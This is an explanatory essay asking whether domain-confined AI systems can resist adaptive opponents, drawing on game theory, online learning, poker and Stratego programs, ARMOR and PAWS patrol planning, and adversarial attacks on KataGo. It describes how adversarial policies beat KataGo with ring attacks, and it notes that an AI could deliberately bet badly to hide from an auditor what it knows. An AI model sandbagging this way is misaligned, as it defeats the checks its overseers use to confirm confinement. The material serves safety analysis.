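Suppose an AI manages an office building, and some of its actions are requests to the night guard. The transition probabilities then include how likely he is to unlock a door if the AI asks politely, and how likely if it tells him there is a fire. If the AI is competent at enough long goals that involve him, it must have learned these probabilities, which amount to a human model. Builders therefore can't make an AI good at a wide range of tasks involving people while keeping it ignorant of how people behave.

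However, the model could be a table of frequencies with nothing about the guard's beliefs or fears. Yudkowsky might allow such a table on the whitelist of his behaviorist genie. Also, the theorem shows only that the information is in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also doesn't show that the AI must understand every field, which the argument against domain confinement requires. It covers only transitions between states on a finite list. If the list includes the guard's answers but not his debts, the AI can know exactly how often he says yes without knowing that a thief could bribe him. The proof extracts each transition's probability from goals about that transition, so an AI that is excellent at ventilation but very bad at dealing with the guard may know nothing about him. A developer who confines an AI to ventilation has already accepted that it will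 be very bad at dealing with the guard.

The proof may be more useful to people who want to check that an AI is confined. An auditor without access to the AI's internal workings could in principle give it a series of either-or goals about people and see whether its bets are any good. Good bets would show that a supposedly ignorant AI knows something about people. But an AI with an accurate model could still bet badly, either because it plans poorly or on purpose to hide what it knows, so the test could not prove ignorance.

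Richens and colleagues also conclude that an AI, whether broad or narrow, can be reliably competent at long tasks only in domains where it can learn a good model of what happens. If thieves are too unpredictable to model, no AI can be this reliable against them, whatever else it knows. It will have to learn during the task, and only as fast as it encounters thieves.

### Opponents who adapt, and tasks that end at once

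An adaptive adversary breaks the assumption that the probabilities never change. The guard may believe the story about a fire half the time, but never again once his manager tells him it was false. Even an accurate estimate from last month's behaviour would then no longer predict his response.

Including the guard's memories in the state repairs this. He then has one fixed probability of believing the story after hearing it once and another after hearing it twice. But the number of states grows very quickly. If his answer depends on which of two excuses the AI used on each of the last 20 nights, there are more than a million histories to distinguish. The AI would also have to see what he remembers and be able to reach every state from every other, which is impossible because nobody can make a guard forget a trick or undo a bank robbery.

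An adversary who changes the environment may also force the agent to know more. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that this is strictly more than an agent needs to achieve many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose a camera always fails on the nights when thieves park their van outside. In a fixed environment, the AI can do well by knowing only that the van and the failures occur together. Once the thieves begin to arrive on foot, it needs to know whether the van was jamming the camera or the thieves chose nights when the camera was already broken.

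These points suggest that an AI facing an adversary needs more than the 2025 theorem requires, but the theorem does not prove it. A second theorem in the same paper exempts agents that have to achieve their goal with their next action. Such an agent can be perfect without a world model. To choose between two doors, it needs to know which is more likely to open, but not whether that door opens 90% of the time or 9%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't put any limits on the transition probabilities by watching such an agent.

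A spam filter that judges each message separately comes close to this case. It may have to know a lot about what spam looks like, but it doesn't have to predict how spammers will respond to being blocked, although its owners do if they want it to keep working next year.

### Hidden states and less general agents

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed several of the original assumptions, including that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes proved that an agent with a failure rate below one half can't avoid learning a world model by acting at random, though its behaviour reveals somewhat less than if it didn't randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the largest possible error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise. An agent with a higher failure rate may not need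 to learn anything, because flipping a coin between the two halves of every either-or goal does at least half as well as the best possible agent.

Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals an agent has to be good at. The original proof used goals with a huge number of alternative ways to succeed, but his needs only goals with two, such as getting the door either to open r times in a row or to stay shut s times in a row. The result therefore also covers agents with slightly narrower abilities, though they still have to handle long goals.

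The theorem also extends to environments that the agent can only partly see. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to what actually happens, not to what the agent observes. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and still have the best possible chance of success, so it needs its knowledge only to decide which half of the goal to bet on. It may succeed without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if speed mattered, because wandering would no longer be the best plan.

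It can also fail if the goals refer to observations, which matters a lot in security. A bank's AI may have to learn about thefts that nobody notices if its goal is to prevent thefts, but if its goal is to keep the alarm log empty, it can ignore any thief who doesn't set off the alarm.

### The grain of truth problem

None of these results explains how an agent could learn to predict an opponent who is learning about it at the same time. In the usual mathematical model of learning, which is Bayesian, the learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its opponent, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict well. However, it can never believe a hypothesis outside that set. Its initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero.

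Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in a game that repeats forever has a grain of truth and plays the best response to its own beliefs, the players learn to predict one another. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

The difficulty is finding a set of hypotheses that makes this possible. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other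 seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is itself one of the strategies each player considers possible, so both have a grain of truth.

If the set also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, a player who has defected may find it worthwhile to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy in the set behaves like that, so her best response is now outside the set, and her opponent, who has the same hypotheses, can no longer be sure of learning to predict her. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two such agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

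### Why rational players may fail to predict each other

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that no forecasting method can predict every possible opponent. For example, a police program might predict each night which of two streets a burglar will visit. A burglar with a copy of the program can run it and go to the street with the lower predicted probability. If the program gives High Street a 70% chance, he goes to Mill Lane, and the forecast for each street is wrong by 70 percentage points. The error is at least 50 points every night. More data will not help the police, nor will knowledge of chemistry, psychology or anything else, because the burglar has the same data and runs whatever program they use.

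This burglar may be unrealistic, so Nachbar's main theorem is about players who are only trying to win. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose Ann settles on a definite plan because it is the best response to her beliefs about Bob. Some plan of Bob's would beat hers in every round. If her beliefs allowed her to learn to predict that plan, she would do better by reacting to it, so her own plan would not be the best response. Her beliefs must therefore rule out Bob's plan, or come so close to ruling it out that she could never learn to predict it. Yet Bob's plan is hardly more complicated than hers, since he only has to work out what she will do and show the coin that beats her.

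Nachbar therefore requires beliefs to be "neutral". Roughly, a player who takes a strategy seriously must also take trivial variations of it seriously, and the sets of strategies that the two players take seriously must follow the same rules. He proves that in many repeated games, no neutral set of strategies allows players both to learn to predict every strategy in the set and to find a best response within it. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) describes the result as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. So if a machine can learn to predict all opponents up to some level of complexity, its own best response will be more complex than that. An equally capable opponent has the same problem when predicting the machine.

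Nachbar's theorem shows that cautious beliefs do not ensure successful prediction, but it does not show that prediction must fail or is even likely to. In *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn the strategies that are optimal to play, not every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers.

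Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a different obstacle. When one player acts on a prediction, the other sees it and may change his behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. In matching pennies, the only stable outcome is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. But a rational player will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Foster and Young change each player's payoffs by small random amounts that the other can't see, so an exact tie has probability zero and neither player randomises. If the players could predict each other, they would exploit the predictions, which would then fail. Foster and Young conclude that in some situations perfectly rational players can't learn to predict one another just by watching what they do.

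These theorems weaken the version of the argument against domain confinement that says an AI must predict a clever opponent to defend against him. If that were true, a broad AI would often fail too. A broad AI may still do better than a narrow one against ordinary criminals, who have habits and are not perfectly rational. But that advantage is a matter of degree, and no theorem shows how large it is.

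### A solution that nobody can run

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. It contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, as well as the best responses of players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from the set. The main obstacle is an infinite regress, in which Ann's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Ann's, and neither finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that any program may consult. It answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", even if that program also consults the oracle.

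A program could seemingly create a paradox by asking the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with equal odds. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is wrong. In effect, the solution correctly predicts the odds of each output but not which one the program will give next.

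An ordinary computer can approximate one of these oracles with an endless calculation whose answers eventually settle, which makes the oracle "limit computable". But nobody can tell when the answers have settled, so a user never knows whether the current forecast is close to the right one. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical.

They also found that a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. A player who starts with a strong belief that any departure from her routine leads to permanent disaster never departs from it, so she never finds out that she was wrong. In their example, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The second player loses two rounds in three but never changes. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability,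 acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the players do this, their play gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium.

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) supplied the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also allowed more than two actions, showed that limit-computable strategies are enough throughout, and explained how the solution avoids the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the set there is a similar one that doesn't randomise, which is false of this set. Foster and Young's theorem requires changing the payoffs by arbitrary amounts, but this set includes only payoffs that the programs can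 represent.

A bank could not use these results against thieves. They require endless calculation, and the players all have to consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real people. They suggest that a shared oracle might make sense for members of a common culture or other partly cooperative groups. The players also have to follow the prescribed learning methods, which a thief has no reason to do. Finally, the theorems describe what happens eventually, with no deadline, so the thieves may already have taken the money by then.

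Another approach is to use hypotheses that cover only part of the world. A forum post, *fixed points in mortal population games*, mentions infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent can have partial models, much as Newton's laws predict a falling object but not the weather. This suits a domain-confined AI fairly well, because it could model the vault precisely without modeling the thief, and prepare for the worst he could do.

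### Doing well without an opponent model

The theory of online learning goes further and does without a model of the opponent altogether. A player chooses one of N listed actions in each of T rounds. After each round it learns how much every action would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its own total loss minus the total loss of the single action that turned out best. A simple algorithm keeps the expected regret to at most

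√( (T/2) ln N ),

whatever the opponent does. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

The algorithm starts by giving every action equal weight. In each round it picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η = √(8 ln N / T). In this example η is about 0.043, so losing a full point cuts an action's weight by about 4%.

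The proof tracks the sum of the weights. If the player loses a lot, the heavily weighted actions must be losing a lot, so the sum shrinks quickly. But the sum can't fall below the weight of the best action, which shrinks only as fast as that action loses. Comparing these two limits on the sum shows that the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η minimizes this bound, making each term about 54.

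Suppose a bank has ten ways to check a payment and time to use only one on each of 10,000 fraudulent payments. If the best single check would have missed 2,000 frauds, the bank can expect to miss at most about 2,107, even without knowing in advance which check was best. The calculation doesn't use the fraudsters' methods, so the limit holds whether they forge documents, bribe a clerk or invent a new trick. It holds even if they know the bank's algorithm for choosing checks and everything it has done so far, as long as they can't see its next random choice.

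This guarantee holds in the worst case, even against people who can draw on any field, and the AI doesn't need to understand those fields. It does require the bank to find out afterwards which checks would have worked. If the bank learns only whether the check it used worked, a similar algorithm has a bound of √(2TN ln N), or about 679.

The first limitation is that the guarantee compares the player only with the best single action on the list. If none of the ten checks can detect a bribed clerk, the best of them might miss 9,000 frauds, and the guarantee then allows the player to miss 9,107. Even when the list is good, the best single action can be too low a standard. Suppose the fraudsters alternate between forged documents and stolen passwords, and each check catches only one of the two. Any single check misses half the frauds, but a clerk who noticed the pattern would catch them all by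 alternating checks.

The bank could add "alternate between the two checks" to its list as a separate action. Lengthening the list raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of N. With a million actions, it rises only from 107 to 263. But someone still has to think of the actions, which is the difficulty with an open-ended task.

The second catch is that regret doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to different play. Suppose the algorithm plays 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. Each player loses 0.2 points if both cooperate and 0.6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting loses less in any given round, whatever tit for tat does, so the algorithm drifts towards defecting all the time. A player who always defects loses about 6,000 points. Her regret is zero, because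 cooperating against the moves her opponent actually made would have lost almost 10,000. But if she had cooperated from the start, he would have cooperated too, and she would have lost only 2,000. She needs some model of how he responds to her to see this, though a very small one would do.

Regret also adds up losses over many rounds. A large bank can survive 107 extra frauds, but a bound of 107 extra failures is useless against a rogue AI that only has to succeed once.

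The second catch does less harm in a closed game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the fugitive at the river with three bridges is replaced by a smuggler who sends 10,000 parcels across, one at a time. He knows nothing about the rocks, the cobras or the pursuer, but after each crossing he learns how risky each bridge was. Whatever the pursuer does, the smuggler would have lost at most 40.5% of his parcels on average by always using the best single bridge. With three actions, his regret is at most 74 parcels, so he can expect to lose at most about 41.2%, compared with the 40.5% he could have guaranteed if he had known all the odds from the start.

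## Opponents within fixed rules in poker, Go and airport patrols

AI programs have beaten the best human players at poker and Stratego without studying any human games, because the rules limit what an opponent can do. Police and park rangers have used related calculations to plan patrols, even though criminals don't have to follow fixed rules. But fixed rules alone don't make a program safe from an adversary. Researchers have trained opponents that play Go badly and still beat one of the strongest Go programs in almost every game.

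### A guard with two targets

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two targets each night. Target A is worth 10 to a thief and target B is worth 5, and he gets nothing if he picks the guarded one. If the guard always protects A, the thief takes 5 from B every night. If she protects A with probability p and B otherwise, he can expect 10(1 − p) from A and 5p from B. These are equal when p is two-thirds, and he can then expect 3.33 from either target.

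This limit holds whatever the thief thinks, as long as he can't find out where she is tonight. Her strategy is one half of a Nash equilibrium, like the fugitive's choice of bridges, and working it out takes only a list of targets and their values.

Now suppose the building also contains a target C, worth 8, which nobody put on the list. The guard is never there, so the thief takes 8 every night. The calculation still gives 3.33, and would do so however many targets were missing from the list.

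If somebody had mentioned C, the same method would have put the guard at A on 53% of nights, at C on 41% and at B on 6%, limiting the thief's expected gain to 4.71. The method can easily handle a third target, but a person has to notice that the target exists. Wrong values also help the thief. If A is really worth 20, the original odds give him an expected gain of 6.67, while the correct odds would have limited it to 4.

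### How Pluribus plays poker

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) observe that the superhuman programs for such games, including chess, Go and two-player poker, all came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than trying to find an opponent's weaknesses.

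The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring for a lemonade stand and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player separately works out an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the stands will probably be unevenly spaced. Equilibria are also very hard to compute in games with more than two players. When Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, they therefore aimed only to beat top professionals consistently.

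Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It could do this because it had access to every player's strategy. It added each difference to a running total for that action, then chose actions with higher totals more often. This method is related to the regret-minimising algorithm for choosing payment checks. In a two-player game, the average strategy it produces approaches an equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed with six players.

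The full game has too many situations to analyze one by one, so Pluribus considers at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treats similar hands as identical. With these simplifications, computing a rough "blueprint" strategy for the whole game took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. In later rounds, or when an opponent bets an unusual amount, it looks a limited distance ahead and works out a more detailed strategy for its current situation.

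Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess, because the value of a future position depends on how the opponents would react to the player's whole strategy. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. A player who assumes that her opponent will always mix the three moves evenly would conclude that playing rock every time is as good as any other strategy, but her opponent could then switch to paper and beat her.

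To avoid this mistake, Pluribus assumes that each player may finish the hand in any of four ways, by following the blueprint or one of three versions of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. It also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its cards. The four strategies are the closest thing it has to a human model, and they include no information about particular people, such as who gets impatient after losing a big pot.

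### Results against professionals

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played against Pluribus five at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. After a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or 480 in total. A big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of a hand. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such players. The standard error was 0.025, so the true margin could be close to zero or about twice as large. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand.

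Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not adapt to its opponents, but the professionals could track its habits and adapt to it because every player kept the same alias. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), one of them, Darren Elias, said its major strength was mixing its actions at random, which people try to do but mostly can't do consistently.

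Ataraxos, a more recent program, had the same disadvantage against a single opponent. It plays Stratego, a board game in which both sides hide the identities of their pieces, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ataraxos trained against itself for a few thousand dollars. One of its networks infers the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far, but it learned only from games between copies of Ataraxos. Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He knew it wouldn't adapt to him and had time to prepare between games. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

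A fixed strategy gives up some winnings against weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who notices the habit can win every time by playing paper. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a program that learns from previous hands how to profit from an opponent's mistakes. The program profited from deliberately flawed opponents in two very small versions of poker and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. Brown and Sandholm warn that players who depart from equilibrium usually become exploitable themselves, because the opponent may change his habits at any moment.

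These results show that a program can beat clever, adaptive people without a detailed model of them. They are weaker evidence that the programs are unbeatable. The professionals had 12 days and no copy of Pluribus to practise on, and Brown and Sandholm withheld its code to protect commercial poker. Brown and Sandholm also mention that top players of the video games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2 lost to AIs at first but learned to beat them with experience, and suspect that the training methods for those AIs did not reach an equilibrium.

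### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

KataGo is a free Go program that also learned by playing against itself. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 after studying it for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, though some analysts had thought even a top professional might need six. He said afterwards that he couldn't be sure of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap.

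Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs only to beat KataGo. These attackers could make only legal moves. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position and get its output, but had no access to its internal workings. Each attacker started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

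The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that does not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

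KataGo's search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

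The attacker is so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs can beat it. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned its method by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

KataGo's training explains part of this. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches an equilibrium that nobody can exploit, but Go has far too many positions for a program to cover. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who tries to build these rings. Thousands of people had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did.

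The attacker is itself a very narrow AI. It models only Go and KataGo, but it can predict KataGo's moves by running KataGo's own network, just as the burglar with a copy of the police's forecasting program can run it to see the forecasts.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The existing attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

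In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was to apply the developers' own remedy for longer. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat the attacker. The third was to change the type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate large groups badly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction.

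| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
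| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The win rate of the separately trained attacker in the nine-round experiment fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits instead of 512.

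Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. But the defender has to be ready for every variation of the ring, because an attacker needs only one that works. The variations look almost the same to a human, and an expert can easily explain to a beginner how to deal with all of them. KataGo can't use such an explanation. It has to learn from examples, and it didn't generalise from one kind of ring to the next.

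Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in another two-player contest. The methods generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But a program trained to exploit these players still learned to beat each of them in more than half of its games, so none had come close to an equilibrium.

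It isn't clear that knowledge of other fields would have prevented KataGo's losses, since its opponents used only legal moves. It lacked a fact about Go that amateurs easily learn. Its failure counts against the hope that turning a task into a closed game will make a narrow AI reliable, but it isn't evidence that a defender must understand every field. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications, where the rules don't limit the attacker to a few hundred possible moves.

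### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

From August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and from November also to assign dog patrols to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police had too few officers to cover everything, and attackers could watch them for weeks to find gaps. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so a checkpoint open one day would be closed the next.

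ARMOR treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a response. The police are the leader. The attacker knows how often each checkpoint is open, but not where the police will be today. Pita and colleagues show why committing first can help with a small example, in which the leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
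|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should choose top, which pays her one point more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he chooses left and she gets 2. If she commits to bottom where he can see it, he chooses right and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between top and bottom, left is worth 0.5 to him on average and right is worth 1, so he chooses right and she gets 3.5 on average. She can raise this to almost 3.67 by choosing top slightly less than two-thirds of the time, because right still pays him slightly more than left.

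In the example of the guard and the thief, committing first makes no difference, because the thief's gain is exactly the guard's loss. The airport is different, since an attacker may benefit from publicity even if the police catch him. The police also don't know who will attack, so ARMOR considers several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. There might be a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur, for example. The program finds the odds of choosing each patrol that give the police the best average result if each type of attacker responds in its own best interest. In the largest game, the police had 784 ways to assign dogs, and each type of attacker had eight options, which were to attack one of seven terminals or stay away. With four types, ARMOR could solve it within 80 seconds.

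The police and the researchers provided everything else. The roads and terminals came from the layout of the airport, and the number of attacker types came from discussions with the police. The payoffs depended on how likely a checkpoint was to catch an attacker in heavy traffic and on how much damage he could do from each road. Officers could require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, for instance if they had intelligence about a road. ARMOR warned them if a change would undermine its randomisation, but it couldn't overrule them. Its first schedules for the dogs specified every movement, but officers preferred a looser version that let them respond to events.

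Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that gave every option the same chance. ARMOR scored higher in almost every case, and three dog teams that followed its schedule scored better than six assigned with equal odds. However, these scores came from the same payoffs and attacker model that ARMOR was built to optimise, so they are evidence that the calculation works, but not that the payoffs are right or that the list of targets is complete. More usefully, ARMOR's odds hardly changed as the share of one of two attacker types varied from 10% to 90%, so the police didn't need an accurate estimate of that share.

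The evidence from actual use is thin. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues admit that this was not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows how many arrests police would have made under the old schedule. Attacks on airports are also so rare that a few years without one would prove very little.

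### Poachers who don't choose perfectly

ARMOR assumes that attackers always pick their best option. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption in a program that plans foot patrols against poachers. The program divides a forest into one-kilometre squares and treats each as a target, with a value that depends mainly on how many animals live there. Poachers set snares in a square, and rangers who patrol enough of it remove them.

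PAWS predicts the poachers' choices with a model called SUQR. For each square, it calculates a score from three things:

score = w₁ × (chance of a patrol) + w₂ × (reward if no patrol comes) + w₃ × (penalty if one does)

The probability that a poacher chooses a square is proportional to e raised to its score, so he is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one square as another that scores one point lower. Researchers estimate the three weights from data on people's choices. Fang and colleagues adopted this model because it had predicted people's choices better than other models in experiments. Real poachers often settle for a good square, whereas a perfectly rational poacher would always go to the one with the highest expected payoff.

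The guard with two targets can gain from such a model. Suppose her thief goes to A on 90% of nights out of habit, whatever she does. If she always guards A, she loses an average of 0.5 a night, compared with 3.33 if she uses the equilibrium odds. But if the thief notices and moves to B, she loses 5 every night. PAWS has some protection against this, because it still chooses patrol routes at random and the researchers analyse new data and update the game every few months. Between updates, its patrols depend partly on poachers behaving as they did before.

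SUQR is a model of human behavior, but it contains only three numbers and can't be used to deceive anyone. It includes nothing about why people poach, so it couldn't predict the effect of a new factory that offered them jobs.

The first field tests showed that the program did not account well for terrain. In Uganda, it sent rangers across a lake, which they walked around. In Malaysia, it sent them up slopes that were far too steep, so they took a different route. Fang and colleagues then went on patrol and learned that ridges matter because tigers, poachers and rangers all prefer to walk along them. They rebuilt the program around a map of ridges, streams and other easy paths, divided into 50-metre squares. They also replaced each target's exact value with a range, because nobody knows precisely where the animals are.

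In Malaysia, rangers on PAWS patrols found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, such as old camps and marks on trees, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The PAWS patrols also covered only 130 kilometres, compared with 625 for the survey. Finding more signs doesn't prove that fewer animals died, because the increase could come from searching in better places or from more poaching.

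A later version relies more on machine learning to predict which areas are at risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* notes that this is difficult partly because the data may contain only one example of poaching for every 200 records without it. Rangers can also miss a well-hidden snare, so a record without poaching may be wrong.

### Which premise fails

The argument against domain confinement starts from the premises that success depends on other agents and that those agents respond to the system. Both are true of poker, Stratego and Go, so Pluribus and Ataraxos show that these two premises alone do not make broad knowledge necessary. The further premise, that an opponent can draw on any field, is false inside these games because the rules allow only a fixed set of moves.

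The argument still holds outside the games. If two poker players secretly told each other their cards, Pluribus would keep playing its fixed strategy, and the organisers would have to catch them. An attacker at Los Angeles airport could bribe an officer for the day's schedule or find a way in that isn't on the list of roads. ARMOR can't consider either possibility, so it is an exception to the argument only as one part of a project that includes police officers who know about bribery.

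An opponent may also change the rules for the defender. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the actions available to programs that had learned small games, mostly versions of poker, by self-play. In a game with 50 states, this did 2.2 times as much harm as removing actions at random, and in one with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much. Further training did not help the programs recover.

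Some researchers now use a broad AI to write the list. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a system that advises attackers and defenders of computer networks by solving a game on a map of possible attack routes. Experts used to draw these maps by hand from the records of security tests, which could take hours or days. A language model now draws them fast enough to keep up with automated testing, though it sometimes includes routes that loop back on themselves, which the game doesn't allow. A program can detect these loops, but missing routes are much harder to detect because the solver will calculate the best defence for whatever map it receives.

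## Formal verification and cryptography as guarantees against every attacker

A defender doesn't have to predict an attacker's moves if she can prove that none of them will work. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, usually for every possible input. Cryptographers prove similar guarantees against every attacker with limited computing power. Both kinds of proof rest on assumptions that an attacker can try to get around.

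### A proof about every input

Suppose the card reader on an office door looks up each card number in a sorted list, stored as an array of n slots numbered from 0 to n − 1. A program that reads past the end of an array may reveal data stored next to it, such as a password, so the owner wants a proof that the lookup never reads past the end.

The program uses binary search. It keeps track of the lowest and highest slots that could still hold the card number, starting with low = 0 and high = n − 1. As long as low is not greater than high, it reads the slot halfway between them:

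mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

If the number in that slot is too small, the program sets low to mid + 1. If it is too large, the program sets high to mid − 1. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, low is at least 0 and high is at most n − 1.
2. If that is true before a read, mid lies between low and high, so the slot exists.
3. After the read, low can only have gone up and high can only have gone down, so the condition in step 1 still holds for the next read.

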